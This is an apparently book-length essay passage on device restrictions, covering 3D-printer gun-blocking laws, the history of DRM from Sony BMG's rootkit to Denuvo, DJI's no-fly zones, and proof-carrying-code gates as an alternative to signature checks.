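State legislators have returned to mandates, this time for public safety. 3D printers build objects from digital designs, and some people use them to make guns without serial numbers, which police find hard to trace. Police reported about 1,600 privately made guns to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023 (Lieb, 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*). The figures don't separate 3D-printed guns from the rest.

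A 3D printer receives a text file of thousands to millions of simple commands, such as moving from one point to another while pushing out plastic, as EFF explains. A program called a slicer produces these commands from the design, and the file does not describe the finished object. The state bills would require software to compare each file with known gun parts before printing and refuse any that match. A games console only has to check who signed a program, but the printer would accept files from anybody and would have to determine what object each one produces.

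The table compares the three states.

| | New York | California, AB 2047 | Washington, HB 2321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine must refuse to make | Guns, unfinished frames, major components, parts that convert a gun into a machine gun | Guns and machine-gun conversion devices | Guns, unfinished frames, machine-gun conversion parts |
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines |
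| Who sets the standard | A state agency, advised by a working group | The state justice department, after a private standards body | The state attorney general |
| Who vouches for each model | Not specified | Possibly the manufacturer | The manufacturer, under penalty of perjury |
| Start of the sales ban | One year after the state issues rules | One year after the state issues rules | July 2027 |
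| Status in October 2026 | Law, not yet in effect for printer sales | Law, not yet in effect for printer sales | Dead |

New York's governor signed its law on 27 May 2026, according to NRA-ILA's *New York* (2026), a notice from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives the working group a year to recommend standards and the state another nine months to issue rules. If the group finds that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group finds that it is. Once the ban applies, buyers will need a state gunsmith's licence, a federal firearms licence and the attorney general's written approval to get an unrestricted printer, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026).

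California's bill changed much more before the governor signed it on 26 September. At first, the state would have certified the detection software itself, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). In later drafts, manufacturers would have vouched for their own printers, and the state would have published a list of approved models. The final law depends on ASTM International, a private standards organisation, publishing a standard that shows the technology is feasible. If ASTM hasn't done so by July 2029, the state can stop checking for one. Even if the state accepts a standard in July 2027, it could take two years to issue rules, and the sales ban would start a year after that, in 2030.

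Washington's governor signed HB 2320 in March, but it concerns people who intend to make illegal guns and has little effect on ordinary printing, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*. HB 2321, which would have required the blocking software, went to a committee on 12 January and did not advance. BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) lists it as dead from 12 March.

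#### Open-source printers

Many owners run open-source firmware on their printers and can install modified versions. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) would have required the blocking software to resist "a user with significant technical skill". If that software were in the firmware, the manufacturer would have had to stop owners from installing their own firmware, as console makers do. If it were in the slicer, the printer could have accepted commands only from slicers that proved their identity. An open-source slicer might have qualified, but a modified copy probably wouldn't have. Stallman and Anderson objected to trusted computing for the same reason.

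California's June draft would have required the state to consider designs compatible with open-source printers, provided they were as hard to defeat as other designs, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). It would also have made disabling the filter a crime. EFF argued that this would in effect criminalise third-party open-source firmware, according to Tom's Hardware's May report, *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. That was somewhat overstated, because prosecutors would have had to show that an owner who disabled the filter intended to make guns. The final law contains neither the crime nor the provision on open-source designs.

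#### Objections to the filters

EFF (2026) also objected that printers tied to one company's software would lock customers in. In *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, Farrar reports fears that states or companies could later extend the filter to protest symbols or spare parts, though nobody has announced plans to. Anderson worried that remote deletion could be extended in the same way.

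The more immediate problem is whether the filters will work. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology was ready. Bill Decker, who runs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' legislation but told Lieb that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* notes that someone might defeat database matching by changing a part's dimensions or splitting it into pieces. This is another class break, because once somebody posts a version that the filter misses, everyone can print it until the database includes it.

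A looser filter that catches altered parts will also block more harmless objects. Lieb gives the example of an S-shaped wall hook that resembles a part used to make a gun fire automatically. Suppose people send a million files to their printers and 100 of them are gun parts. A filter that catches 90 percent of the gun parts and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else will stop 90 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects. These rates are invented, but because gun parts are rare, most of what even a fairly accurate filter blocked would be harmless.

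People who want to print guns can also keep using old printers, because the laws cover sales, not ownership. Decker estimates that the world already has more than 3 million printers. EFF (2026) points out that others can build a printer from widely available parts. Supporters of the laws are relying on most would-be gun makers not taking the trouble. That is reasonable for teenagers and impulsive buyers, but less so for people who make guns to sell.

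### What a law can add to a weak lock

Section 1201 worked best against companies that could be found and had money to lose. The owners of thousands of AI chips are mostly companies of this kind, so a legal ban might stop them from unlocking the chips even if the lock were weak. A ban would do much less to stop a foreign government's secret project, or someone who planned to release a virus and already risked life in prison. Protection against them would have to come from making the device hard to break.

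Section 1201 may not cover such devices, because it protects access to copyrighted works, whereas the lock on a DNA synthesiser controls what the machine makes. Legislators would probably need to write a separate ban, as California did before dropping it, and decide how to treat people who look for flaws. If researchers risk prison for reporting a flaw, the manufacturer may not learn of it until somebody has exploited it. California's law protects people who share gun files only to develop or test blocking software.

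A mandate can also overcome the kind of reluctance among manufacturers that held back Palladium, because if every manufacturer must add the same lock, none loses sales by going first. Congress could require locks on AI chips, just as the proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on them. But a mandate doesn't create working technology, and the sales bans in New York and California take effect only after someone shows that a printer can recognise a gun.

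## Restrictions that customers rejected and restrictions they kept

Sony BMG restricted copying of its CDs, and the drone maker DJI kept its customers' drones away from airports, though no law required either company to do so. When a company chooses a restriction itself, customers can complain, sue or buy something else. Companies dropped some voluntary restrictions within weeks under this pressure, while others have lasted for decades with hardly any protest.

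### What Sony BMG's CDs installed

A music CD has no encryption, so any computer can copy it. Sony BMG, then the world's second largest record company, tried to add copy protection with XCP and MediaMax, programs from two small firms. XCP was on 52 titles (more than 4.7 million discs) and MediaMax was on 37 (over 20 million discs). *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (Halderman and Felten, 2006) analyzes both programs. Felten had also led the team that removed the music industry's watermarks.

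An ordinary CD player played the music and ignored the rest of the disc, but a Windows PC automatically ran a program from it. XCP's program displayed a licence agreement and installed itself if the user accepted. While the agreement was displayed, the program looked for nearly 200 copying programs by name and ejected the disc if the user left one running. MediaMax installed its blocking software before showing the agreement and left it on the PC even if the user declined. In some circumstances, MediaMax later switched the software on permanently.

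From then on, the software monitored the CD drive. If another program tried to read a protected disc, XCP replaced the music with noise, and MediaMax made it sound like a badly scratched disc. Each protected disc included a player that typically let people burn three copies but couldn't transfer songs to an iPod. So many customers wanted their music on iPods that Sony BMG gave instructions for getting around its own protection to anyone who filled in a form.

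Customers could stop the program from starting more easily by holding down the Shift key while inserting the disc, or by colouring in the disc's outer edge with a felt-tip pen. Like Biddle and colleagues, Halderman and Felten thought copy protection couldn't keep songs off file-sharing networks. They inferred that Sony BMG wanted to hinder copying between friends and perhaps to charge for uses such as transferring songs to an iPod.

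XCP also installed a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence on a computer. It concealed every file and running program whose name began with a certain prefix, so owners wouldn't find the copy protection and remove it. Felten and Halderman's *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security* describes how Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, found the rootkit during a routine security scan. He published his discovery on 31 October 2005.

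The rootkit hid any program with the right prefix, and at least two pieces of malicious software soon used the prefix to hide from the PC's owner. Whenever somebody inserted a disc, both companies' players also reported the album to a server, although the companies had said they didn't do this.

Careful programming could have prevented some of these faults, but XCP would still have conflicted with the way owners protect their PCs. Owners find out what is running and remove what they don't want, and XCP had to prevent that to stay installed.

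### The uninstallers and the recall

Neither program came with an uninstaller. To get one for XCP, a customer had to fill in an online form, wait days for an e-mail, fill in a second form, install more software and wait for another e-mail. The uninstaller worked only on that PC and only for a limited time.

After complaints, Sony BMG offered simpler uninstallers on the web. Each left behind a component that would download and run code from any address a web page gave it, so a malicious website could take control of a customer's PC after the copy protection had been removed. Sony BMG also issued a patch for a separate flaw in MediaMax, but the first version of the patch could set off the attack it was supposed to prevent.

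Halderman and Felten attribute part of this to differences between the record company and its suppliers. Sony BMG had a valuable brand to protect, while the suppliers were start-ups with few assets. The suppliers also wanted their software on as many PCs as possible, because that made it easier to sell to other record companies. Sony BMG probably didn't know enough about the technology to stop them from risking its reputation.

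Thomas Hesse, a Sony BMG executive, asked in a radio interview why people should care about rootkits when most of them didn't know what one was. Within two weeks the company was recalling the XCP discs from shops, though not the MediaMax ones. Under the 2006 settlement of a customer class action, buyers of XCP discs could exchange them for clean ones and receive either $7.50 and one free album download or three free album downloads. Sony BMG also paid about $5.75 million to some 40 American states and agreed to compensate customers for damaged computers. Its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in January 2007 barred it from installing such software without consent.

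Most people who learn of a security flaw in a popular program complain and install the fix. Halderman and Felten gave three reasons why customers reacted differently to the flaws in music CD software. First, nobody needs software on a music CD, so customers saw no reason to accept the risk. Second, the suppliers had chosen to hide the software and install it without consent, which customers found harder to forgive than a mistake. Third, those choices made the suppliers' actual mistakes worse. MediaMax, for example, kept undoing owners' repairs to its faulty file permissions.

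### Music downloads without DRM

Online music shops sold songs with DRM from the beginning, and customers bought billions of them. Songs from Apple's iTunes Store, which opened in 2003, played on a limited number of computers and on only one portable player, Apple's iPod. Apple's DRM tied customers' music to Apple, much as Anderson had feared trusted computing would tie their documents to Microsoft. This hurt the record companies by making them dependent on one shop. Apple refused to share its DRM, so rival shops could sell songs for the iPod only without DRM.

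In February 2007 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, pointed out that the record companies had sold over 20 billion songs on CDs without DRM the year before, and fewer than 2 billion downloads with it. EMI dropped DRM that spring. The other three major record companies had followed by early 2008, largely through Amazon's new music store, and Apple's store finished removing DRM from its music in 2009.

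Because the companies dropped DRM at different times, Laurina Zhang, a business strategy researcher, could estimate the effect on sales. Suppose monthly album sales rise from 100 to 121 at a company that drops DRM and from 100 to 110 at one that keeps it. The market has grown by 10 percent, and dropping DRM seems to have added another 10 percent, since 121 is 1.1 times 110. Zhang's sample had 5,864 albums by 634 artists, according to Boing Boing's *Study shows removing DRM increased music sales*, and her monthly sales data ran from 1992 to 2012, according to Copyright Evidence's *Zhang (2012)*.

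Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, found that removing DRM raised digital music sales by 10 percent. Lower-selling albums gained 30 percent, and top sellers gained nothing. In an earlier draft, reported in TorrentFreak's *What Piracy?*, the gain was 41 percent for older albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies. Lower-selling albums may have gained more because friends who share songs introduce one another to obscure music, while most people already know the hits.

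The comparison is good evidence that DRM wasn't helping digital sales, but weaker evidence that DRM itself had been putting buyers off. Some of the gain may have come from the better sound of Apple's unprotected songs and from Amazon's shop, which gave people a new place to buy songs without DRM. Some people may also have bought downloads instead of CDs, in which case total sales rose by less than digital sales. The result also can't show what happens when DRM keeps a work from being copied, because pirates already had the songs from CDs.

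Record companies gave up DRM on the music they sold, but it later returned through subscription services such as Spotify, which encrypt the songs people download and lock them when the subscription ends. Few subscribers object to these restrictions.

### *Spore*, the Kindle and the Xbox One

Electronic Arts released the game *Spore* in September 2008. Buyers had to activate it online and could do so on only three computers. Within days, thousands of people had given it the lowest possible rating on Amazon. The company replied that fewer than 1 percent of its customers had ever tried to use a game on more than three computers, but it raised the limit to five and later let customers free up activations. Pirated copies, which had no limit, were available before the game reached the shops. Many people who disliked the restriction must still have bought the game, since it sold about two million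 copies in three weeks by the company's count.

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because the seller had no right to publish them in the United States. Amazon refunded the price, but a student sued because the deletion had made the notes in his copy useless. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the deletion "stupid", and the company offered to restore the books. It settled the lawsuit by promising not to delete books from American customers' Kindles except in a few situations, such as under a court order. People went on buying Kindles. Anderson had expected the power to delete files remotely to grow through court orders, but Amazon used it without one.

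Microsoft announced in June 2013 that its next console, the Xbox One, would have to contact the company's servers every 24 hours or stop playing games. Publishers could limit the resale of games on disc, and an owner could give a game away only once. In return, owners could play without the disc and share their games with up to ten family members. Sony then announced at a trade show that its PlayStation 4 would have no such limits and would cost 100 dollars less, and the audience cheered. Nine days later Microsoft dropped the daily check and the resale limits, along with family sharing.

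### Denuvo and the first weeks of sales

Denuvo, a copy protection system for PC games, first appeared in 2014. Its code is built into the game and repeatedly checks that the copy is legitimate and running on an approved computer. To remove it, a pirate has to find and disable the checks in each game separately, which used to take weeks or months.

Volckmann, of the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between 2014 and 2022, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. He had no sales figures, so he estimated sales from the number of user reviews and players. He compared games that pirates had cracked with uncracked games of the same age. A crack in the first week after release cost about 20 percent of revenue, and one after six weeks cost about 5 percent. After twelve weeks, so little revenue remained that a crack made almost no difference.

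Delaying the crack from the first week until after the sixth would save about 1.5 million dollars for a game that would otherwise earn 10 million. Slashdot gives the average loss as 19 percent, while heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent for the first twelve weeks.

The comparison works only if luck largely determines when pirates crack a game. If they cracked the best games first, for instance, the cracked and uncracked games would have sold differently anyway. Volckmann found that a game's price and ratings didn't explain how quickly pirates cracked it. According to Notebookcheck, this holds only for games that interest the pirates.

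Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study can't show how many customers Denuvo puts off. Its activation limits and online checks can lock out paying customers, and many players believe it slows games down, which Denuvo denies, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. Games with Denuvo get worse ratings than games without it, according to the Rotterdam School of Management's *Studie*. This might be because large publishers use Denuvo most and players dislike them for other reasons. If Denuvo drove away 5 percent of the buyers of the 10-million-dollar game, the publisher would lose 500,000 dollars, a third of what the delay saved.

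Zhang's and Volckmann's results are compatible. DRM on downloads couldn't delay the first pirated copy of a song, since anyone could make one from a CD. A new PC game often had no unprotected version, so until someone cracked Denuvo, people who wanted the game had to buy it or wait. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks at almost no cost, and might win back customers who strongly dislike it.

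In 2026 Denuvo mostly stopped delaying piracy. Pirates began running a hypervisor beneath Windows to intercept Denuvo's checks and supply the answers a legitimate copy would give. They no longer had to take each game apart, and the wait for a pirated copy fell from weeks to hours, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses*. Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* reported that pirates could crack or bypass every known game with Denuvo except a few for virtual-reality headsets.

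To use the bypass, people have to turn off most of the low-level security in Windows and give a pirate's program complete control of the PC. Some won't take that risk, so Volckmann's 20 percent may overstate what an early bypass costs a publisher. Conventional cracks require neither step, but they take more work to make, and a pirate called voices38 was producing most of them.

Denuvo sued the game cracker voices38 in September for bypassing its DRM in 26 games (Van der Sar, *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). The group that had released dozens of Denuvo bypasses disbanded, reportedly because of the lawsuit (VGC, *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker*). At the end of November, Denuvo still had not identified voices38 and had asked the court for 90 more days (ITHome, *Denuvo 追查破解者 voices38 身份未果*, 2026).

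Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, promised updates to counter the bypasses. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* repeats a social media claim that some games may require an online check every 14 days. If so, paying customers would bear the inconvenience, as they would have with the Xbox One.

### Streaming, game stores and banknotes

Every large video streaming service uses DRM. Netflix, which began streaming in 2007, had more than 300 million subscribers by the end of 2024. Subscribers can't keep the films, and some get a poorer picture because their browser or device lacks the approved hardware protection. Hardly anyone cancels over this, since they pay a monthly fee for thousands of films and never expected to own them. In 2023 Netflix began charging subscribers who shared their password with another household. Many complained, but Netflix gained nearly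 six million subscribers in the first quarter after the change reached the United States. DRM doesn't keep new series off pirate sites, where they usually appear within hours.

Steam began much less smoothly. In 2004 its owner, Valve, required everyone who bought *Half-Life 2* to activate it through Steam, even if they had bought a disc in a shop. The servers couldn't cope, and many people couldn't play on the first day. Valve then made Steam more useful by adding automatic updates, large sales, and the ability to download games again on a new PC. Since 2015 it has also refunded most games within two weeks of purchase if the customer has played for less than two hours.

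Steam became the main shop for PC games, although its customers can't resell their games and depend on Valve for access to them. In late 2024 it began telling customers at the checkout that they are buying a licence, after California passed a law requiring such notices, but they did not leave in large numbers.

Copiers and image software that refuse to process banknotes restrict their owners more directly. By the 1990s makers of colour copiers had begun building in currency detectors. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, worked out that one copier recognised a pattern of five small rings printed on euro notes and many others. Adobe later added a detector, supplied by a group of central banks, to its image editor Photoshop without announcing it. Users discovered it in early 2004 when Photoshop wouldn't open pictures of money.

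Some Photoshop users complained that Adobe had installed secret code on their computers to detect images of banknotes, and that artists had lawful reasons to use such images. American law, for instance, allows one-sided reproductions that are much larger or smaller than the real note. The complaints soon faded, and Adobe kept the detector. It is easy to avoid, because anyone can use an older version of Photoshop or a free editor without one. It is aimed at people who might try forging money on an office copier, and professional counterfeiters can work around it.

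### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, introduced its no-fly zones in 2013. The drone compared its GPS position with a map, warned the pilot near a restricted area such as an airport, and would not enter it, according to Fortune (2015). A Senate bill to require this kind of system had stalled. DJI's next version let pilots override some of the restrictions, according to *DJI releases public beta of GEO* (Schroth, 2016).

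In January 2024 DJI began replacing its own no-fly zones in Europe with official maps, promising pilots "more freedom to fly" (DJI, 2024). A year later it turned its American no-fly zones into warnings that a pilot can dismiss. DJI (2025) argued that regulators now had their own rules and that most drones had to broadcast an identifying signal, which made offenders easier to catch. A writer for Commercial UAV News disagreed, because the signal has technical limits and many older drones probably don't send it.

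DJI complained that its own restrictions blocked pilots who already had permission to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could approve a flight near an airport instantly, but the pilot still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the drone. DJI wrote that this had delayed public safety agencies doing "lifesaving work". DJI's zones also didn't match the FAA's, so pilots were unsure where they could fly.

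DJI now describes the system as having "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool", which is hard to reconcile with drones that refused to enter a zone. It denied any political motive for the change. The company faced a possible ban in the United States at the time, though it had planned the change months earlier and had already made it in Europe.

The change took effect on 13 January 2025, days after a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) cited the collision as a reason to doubt that pilots would follow the rules on their own. But the drone was flying illegally while the old system was still in force, so the collision also shows that the locks hadn't kept every drone away. DJI said it had seen no evidence of increased risk in Europe but published no figures.

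### Testing the explanations

The table compares the ten cases. Several explanations overlap in most of them, so the comparison can show that a given explanation isn't enough by itself but can't measure how much each one matters.

| Restriction | Announced to buyers? | Harm to honest customers | Offered in return | Purpose beyond sales | How often honest customers met it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
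| Sony BMG's CDs | Barely | Security holes | Nothing | None | Whenever they used a PC to copy or convert the music | Recalled or discontinued |
| DRM on purchased music | Yes | Songs tied to some players | Legal downloads | None | When they changed players | Dropped |
| *Spore*'s activation limit | Partly | Possible loss of the game | Nothing | None | Rarely | Loosened |
| Amazon's deletion of books | No | Lost books and notes | Refund | None | Once | Limited by a promise |
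| Xbox One's online check | Yes | No long offline play | Family sharing | None | Whenever they were offline for a day | Dropped before launch |
| Denuvo | Often | Lockouts, possibly slower games | Nothing | None | Rarely | Still in use |
| Streaming video | Yes | Poorer picture on some devices | Low price, large choice | None | Rarely | Kept |
| Steam | Yes | No resale | Updates, sales, refunds | None | Rarely | Kept |
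| Banknote detection | No | Some lawful images blocked | Nothing | Preventing forgery | Very rarely | Kept |
| DJI's no-fly zones | Yes | Delayed flights | Guidance on where to fly | Air safety | Often, for professionals | Replaced with warnings |

Whether customers accepted a restriction depended less on openness than the Sony BMG affair suggests. Secrecy made customers angrier at Sony BMG, but Adobe kept its detector despite also having hidden it. Microsoft described the Xbox One's restrictions months before the console went on sale, which gave customers time to organise against them.

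Harm to paying customers is a better guide to which restrictions customers rejected. Sony BMG and Amazon, whose restrictions caused the worst harm, apologised or paid compensation. But Denuvo has lasted for twelve years despite constant complaints, presumably because a player who wants a particular game can't buy it from anyone else. Schoen made the same point about films and books, and *Spore*'s sales also fit this explanation.

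Customers rejected Microsoft's plan for the Xbox One even though its terms resembled Steam's and its family sharing was more generous than anything Steam offered at the time. Console owners were used to lending and selling their discs, and they could buy a PlayStation instead. Many have since chosen to download their console games, which they can't resell either. People seem to resent losing something they could already do much more than they mind a new service that never allowed it. This would also explain why they rejected DRM on CDs but accept it from Spotify.

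Most people support preventing counterfeiting, so banknote detection avoided the usual objection that a company was restricting its customers to make more money. Most people also support the purpose of DJI's no-fly zones, but the company removed them even though no law required it to.

The best explanation for that difference is how often each restriction blocked honest people. Most people who own a copier never try to copy money. DJI's locks regularly stopped drone pilots who worked near airports, often when they already had the FAA's permission. The rule was reasonable, but DJI's system had no automatic way to check whether the FAA had made an exception. A DNA synthesiser that stopped a vaccine laboratory's approved order until the manufacturer reviewed it by hand would create the same problem.

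## Checking proofs instead of signatures

DJI's drones could check for DJI's permission to fly but not the FAA's, and Linux usually starts on a PC because Microsoft has signed part of it. In both cases the machine checks who approved the flight or software, not whether it breaks a rule. In *How to build DRM you can trust*, Edward Z. Yang (2012) proposed a machine that would check whether the rule is followed.

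Yang's device has a proof checker and a list of theorems built into the hardware. The theorems describe how any program on the device must behave. Anyone who wants to run a program supplies a proof that it satisfies them, and the checker tests whether each step follows from earlier steps. If the proof is valid, the processor runs the program. Tegmark and Omohundro credit this idea, known as proof-carrying code, to George Necula's 1998 thesis.

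Yang called existing DRM "nearly indistinguishable from spyware" and hoped to persuade the industry to pay for research on proofs instead. He admitted that his system didn't exist. He also thought it would be pointless on an ordinary computer, since people could run a forbidden program on another one. He had in mind machines that do physical things, such as cars, 3D printers and machines that make biological material, and he expected governments to want to regulate them.

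### A radio that stays within its band

One of Yang's examples is a radio whose software must transmit only on legal frequencies. He didn't work it out, but a simplified radio shows how the proof would go. Suppose the law allows transmission between 2,400 and 2,480 megahertz. The software tunes the radio by writing a number, c, to a register, which centres the signal on 2,400 + 5c megahertz. The signal spreads 10 megahertz to either side, so it stays within the band if 5c − 10 is at least 0 and 5c + 10 is at most 80. The theorem is therefore:

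For every possible input, whenever the program writes a number c to the tuning register, 2 ≤ c ≤ 14.

The manufacturer's program lets the user enter any number n from 0 to 255. It writes a value c, which is 2 if n is below 2, 14 if n is above 14, and n otherwise. The proof has three cases, in which c is 2, c is 14, or c is n and n is already between 2 and 14. The checker confirms each case and that there are no others.

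A hobbyist writes a different program, which divides n by 13 and adds 2 to the remainder. The remainder is between 0 and 12, so c is between 2 and 14. The radio runs this program too, although the manufacturer has never seen it. A third program writes n unchanged. If the user enters 200, the radio would transmit at 3,400 megahertz, so the theorem is false for this program and nobody can prove it. Attaching the hobbyist's proof wouldn't help, because the device derives the theorem to be proved from each program's own code.

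The device has to check a program only once, before first running it, so the check doesn't slow the radio down afterwards.

### What each gate lets through

A console or phone has what could be called a signature gate. It runs a program P if P comes with a signature s such that

Verify(maker's public key, P, s) = yes.

A proof gate with theorem T runs P if P comes with a proof π such that

Check(T(P), π) = yes,

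where T(P) is the statement that P obeys T.

Only the key holder can make a valid signature s, and they can make one for any program, including one that breaks the rule. Anyone can look for a valid proof π, but if the checker works correctly, not even the manufacturer can find one for a program that breaks the rule. The table applies both gates to the radio.

| Program | Always stays in the band? | Signature gate | Proof gate |
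|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's, with a signature and a proof | Yes | Runs it | Runs it |
| The hobbyist's, with a proof | Yes | Refuses it | Runs it |
| A faulty update that the manufacturer signed | No | Runs it | Refuses it |
| An old program with neither a signature nor a proof | Yes | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| The program that writes n unchanged | No | Refuses it | Refuses it |

The third row resembles the driver that Nvidia signed and released by mistake. A proof gate would have rejected that driver if anyone could have stated the requirement to mine Ethereum slowly as a theorem. The fourth row shows the drawback of a proof gate, which rejects harmless programs that nobody has proved safe.

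Simon Farnsworth pointed out another difference in a comment on Yang's essay. A proof scheme lets users produce approved code themselves, which would defeat a signature scheme. It also has no signing key that could leak, as Sony's did.

However, a proof gate is only as open as the theorems it requires. If the manufacturer chose "The manufacturer has signed P" as the theorem, a valid signature would prove it, and the gate would be a signature gate.

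### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro extend Yang's idea from programs to actions. Their provable contracts could control drones, robots and factories as well as processors, and check signatures and other cryptographic evidence as well as proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose "meta-contracts", secure hardware that controls how people create and change other contracts. A meta-contract might set a voting procedure for updates or require every contract to obey local law, and the highest-level one might encode basic human values.

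Meta-contracts partly address Anderson's worry about who can change the rules later. If three of five named bodies had to approve a change, one company couldn't make it quietly. But the hardware would have to verify the votes, presumably by checking their digital signatures. The key holders would therefore still decide what must be proved about a program before the hardware runs it.

Tegmark and Omohundro would protect the hardware with sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, acceleration and pressure. If the sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its cryptographic keys, a step engineers call zeroisation. A laboratory machine might also destroy its dangerous chemicals or biological materials. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an attacker could trigger these defences on purpose to disable a machine. Erasing keys also stops only a machine that needs them. An owner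 who disconnected a DNA synthesiser's pumps and valves from its computer and wired them to another might not need the keys.

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that such a device complies "not by fear of sanctions from a court" but because breaking the contract is provably physically impossible. They compare non-compliant code to a perpetual motion machine. The claim needs several assumptions, most of which they list as problems for future research.

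A proof about a program applies to a real device only if the mathematical model matches the device. The proof assumes that the processor carries out every instruction, but Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One by disturbing its power supply so that the processor skipped a step. The model would have to include every such attack. The chip also has to match its design. Tegmark and Omohundro cite researchers who hid a back door in a chip as a single capacitor, which a rare instruction slowly charged until the back door opened. A contract that depends on the outside world also needs accurate sensor data, and somebody could feed a camera false pictures.

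The claim also assumes that dangerous machines have the hardware. That depends on the legal mandate that Tegmark and Omohundro want, so a court would still have to deal with anyone who sold a machine without the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro think the neural networks behind today's chatbots are too messy to verify easily. They expect AI to discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs, though they call this expectation controversial. A chip that enforced their rule today would refuse to run any of the leading chatbots.

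Engineers can already prove something weaker about neural networks. FlashProve, a prototype from the AI company Anthropic and its collaborators, produces a proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Generating the proof took about 72 times as much computing per processor as running the model normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Like remote attestation for a program, the proof shows which model ran but not whether that model is safe.

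### The objections a proof gate answers

Critics of Palladium feared that a few companies would decide which software was acceptable. With a proof gate, Samba's developers could have proved that their file server obeyed the rules, without needing Microsoft to examine it. Stallman's programmers could remove a malicious feature and prove that the altered version obeyed the rules. The rules would also be public. Yang thought people had to be able to read the theorems to write software for the device, and publishing them gives an attacker nothing to copy.

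Yang's essay said that trusted computing, which he wanted to replace, runs only programs that a corporation has signed. Andrew Martin objected in a comment that the Trusted Computing Group's specifications don't set up such a system, that they contain no global secrets, and that Linux had the most advanced support for the TPM. Martin was right about the TPM, which doesn't block anything, but Yang's description fits consoles and iPhones. Martin's reply also doesn't answer Schoen's objection, which was about the bank or website that receives a TPM's report and demands particular software.

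Martin saw Yang's idea as a complement to the TPM. Combining them would shorten the long lists of approved hashes. The TPM could attest that a PC is running a particular proof checker with particular theorems. A bank would then need to recognise only the checker and the theorems, instead of every version of every program, and it wouldn't learn which browser the customer had chosen.

A proof also describes what a program does, which a hash can't. If the proof's assumptions hold, a kernel with a valid proof can't have the kind of flaw the theorem rules out.

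Updates would still cause trouble, because a changed program needs a new proof. The software consultancy Tweag (2026) notes that a small change to a data type can force changes in many proofs. The owner wouldn't need anyone's permission to update the program, but somebody would have to repair the proofs.

### The objections that remain

Someone still has to write the theorems, and a theorem can fail to capture a law's purpose. The radio's theorem limits where it transmits but not how often, so a program that broadcasts noise on one channel all day satisfies it, even though the neighbours lose their wireless connection. Yang compared such a program to a criminal who keeps to the letter of the law, and noted that a computer has no judge to deal with that.

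Copyright law has the same problem, because nobody can list every fair use in advance. American courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing factors that include its purpose and its effect on the market. DRM built on trusted computing permits only a predefined range of uses, as Erickson and Mulligan describe in *The Technical and Legal Dangers of Code-Based Fair Use Enforcement*.

Yang accepted that no theorem could fully define a bioweapon or a safe car. He proposed partial specifications, for example that a car responds to the steering wheel within a set number of milliseconds, or that its navigation system never sends its location to the internet. For harder questions, the theorem could require a program to query a separate chip for a yes or no and follow the answer. A DNA synthesiser's software would then have to prove that it submits every order for screening. The screening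 would only be as good as the chip's list of dangerous sequences, a problem shared by gun-part filters in 3D printers. Yang wanted such chips to have no network connection so that they couldn't report on the owner, but that would also prevent them from receiving an updated list.

He also worried that a company might fit the theorems so closely to its own product that nobody else's program could satisfy them. He was optimistic because complicated specifications are hard to prove anything about, and because outsiders could use any back door that a company left for itself. The first reason is weak, because "the program is exactly this file" is a very simple specification that only one program satisfies.

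A proof gate doesn't give the owner final control either, because allowing Schoen's Owner Override would defeat the gate's purpose. The gate also doesn't close the analog hole, as Yang said, because a camera can still film the screen.

Yang left out the question of whether people can trust the chip. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reported a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, an open design for the part of a data-centre chip that checks its firmware. The flaw could have let unverified firmware run. The same tests found a bug in Linux's eBPF verifier, which examines small programs before they run inside the kernel and rejects any it can't show to be safe. The verifier is one of the closest things to a proof gate in everyday use.

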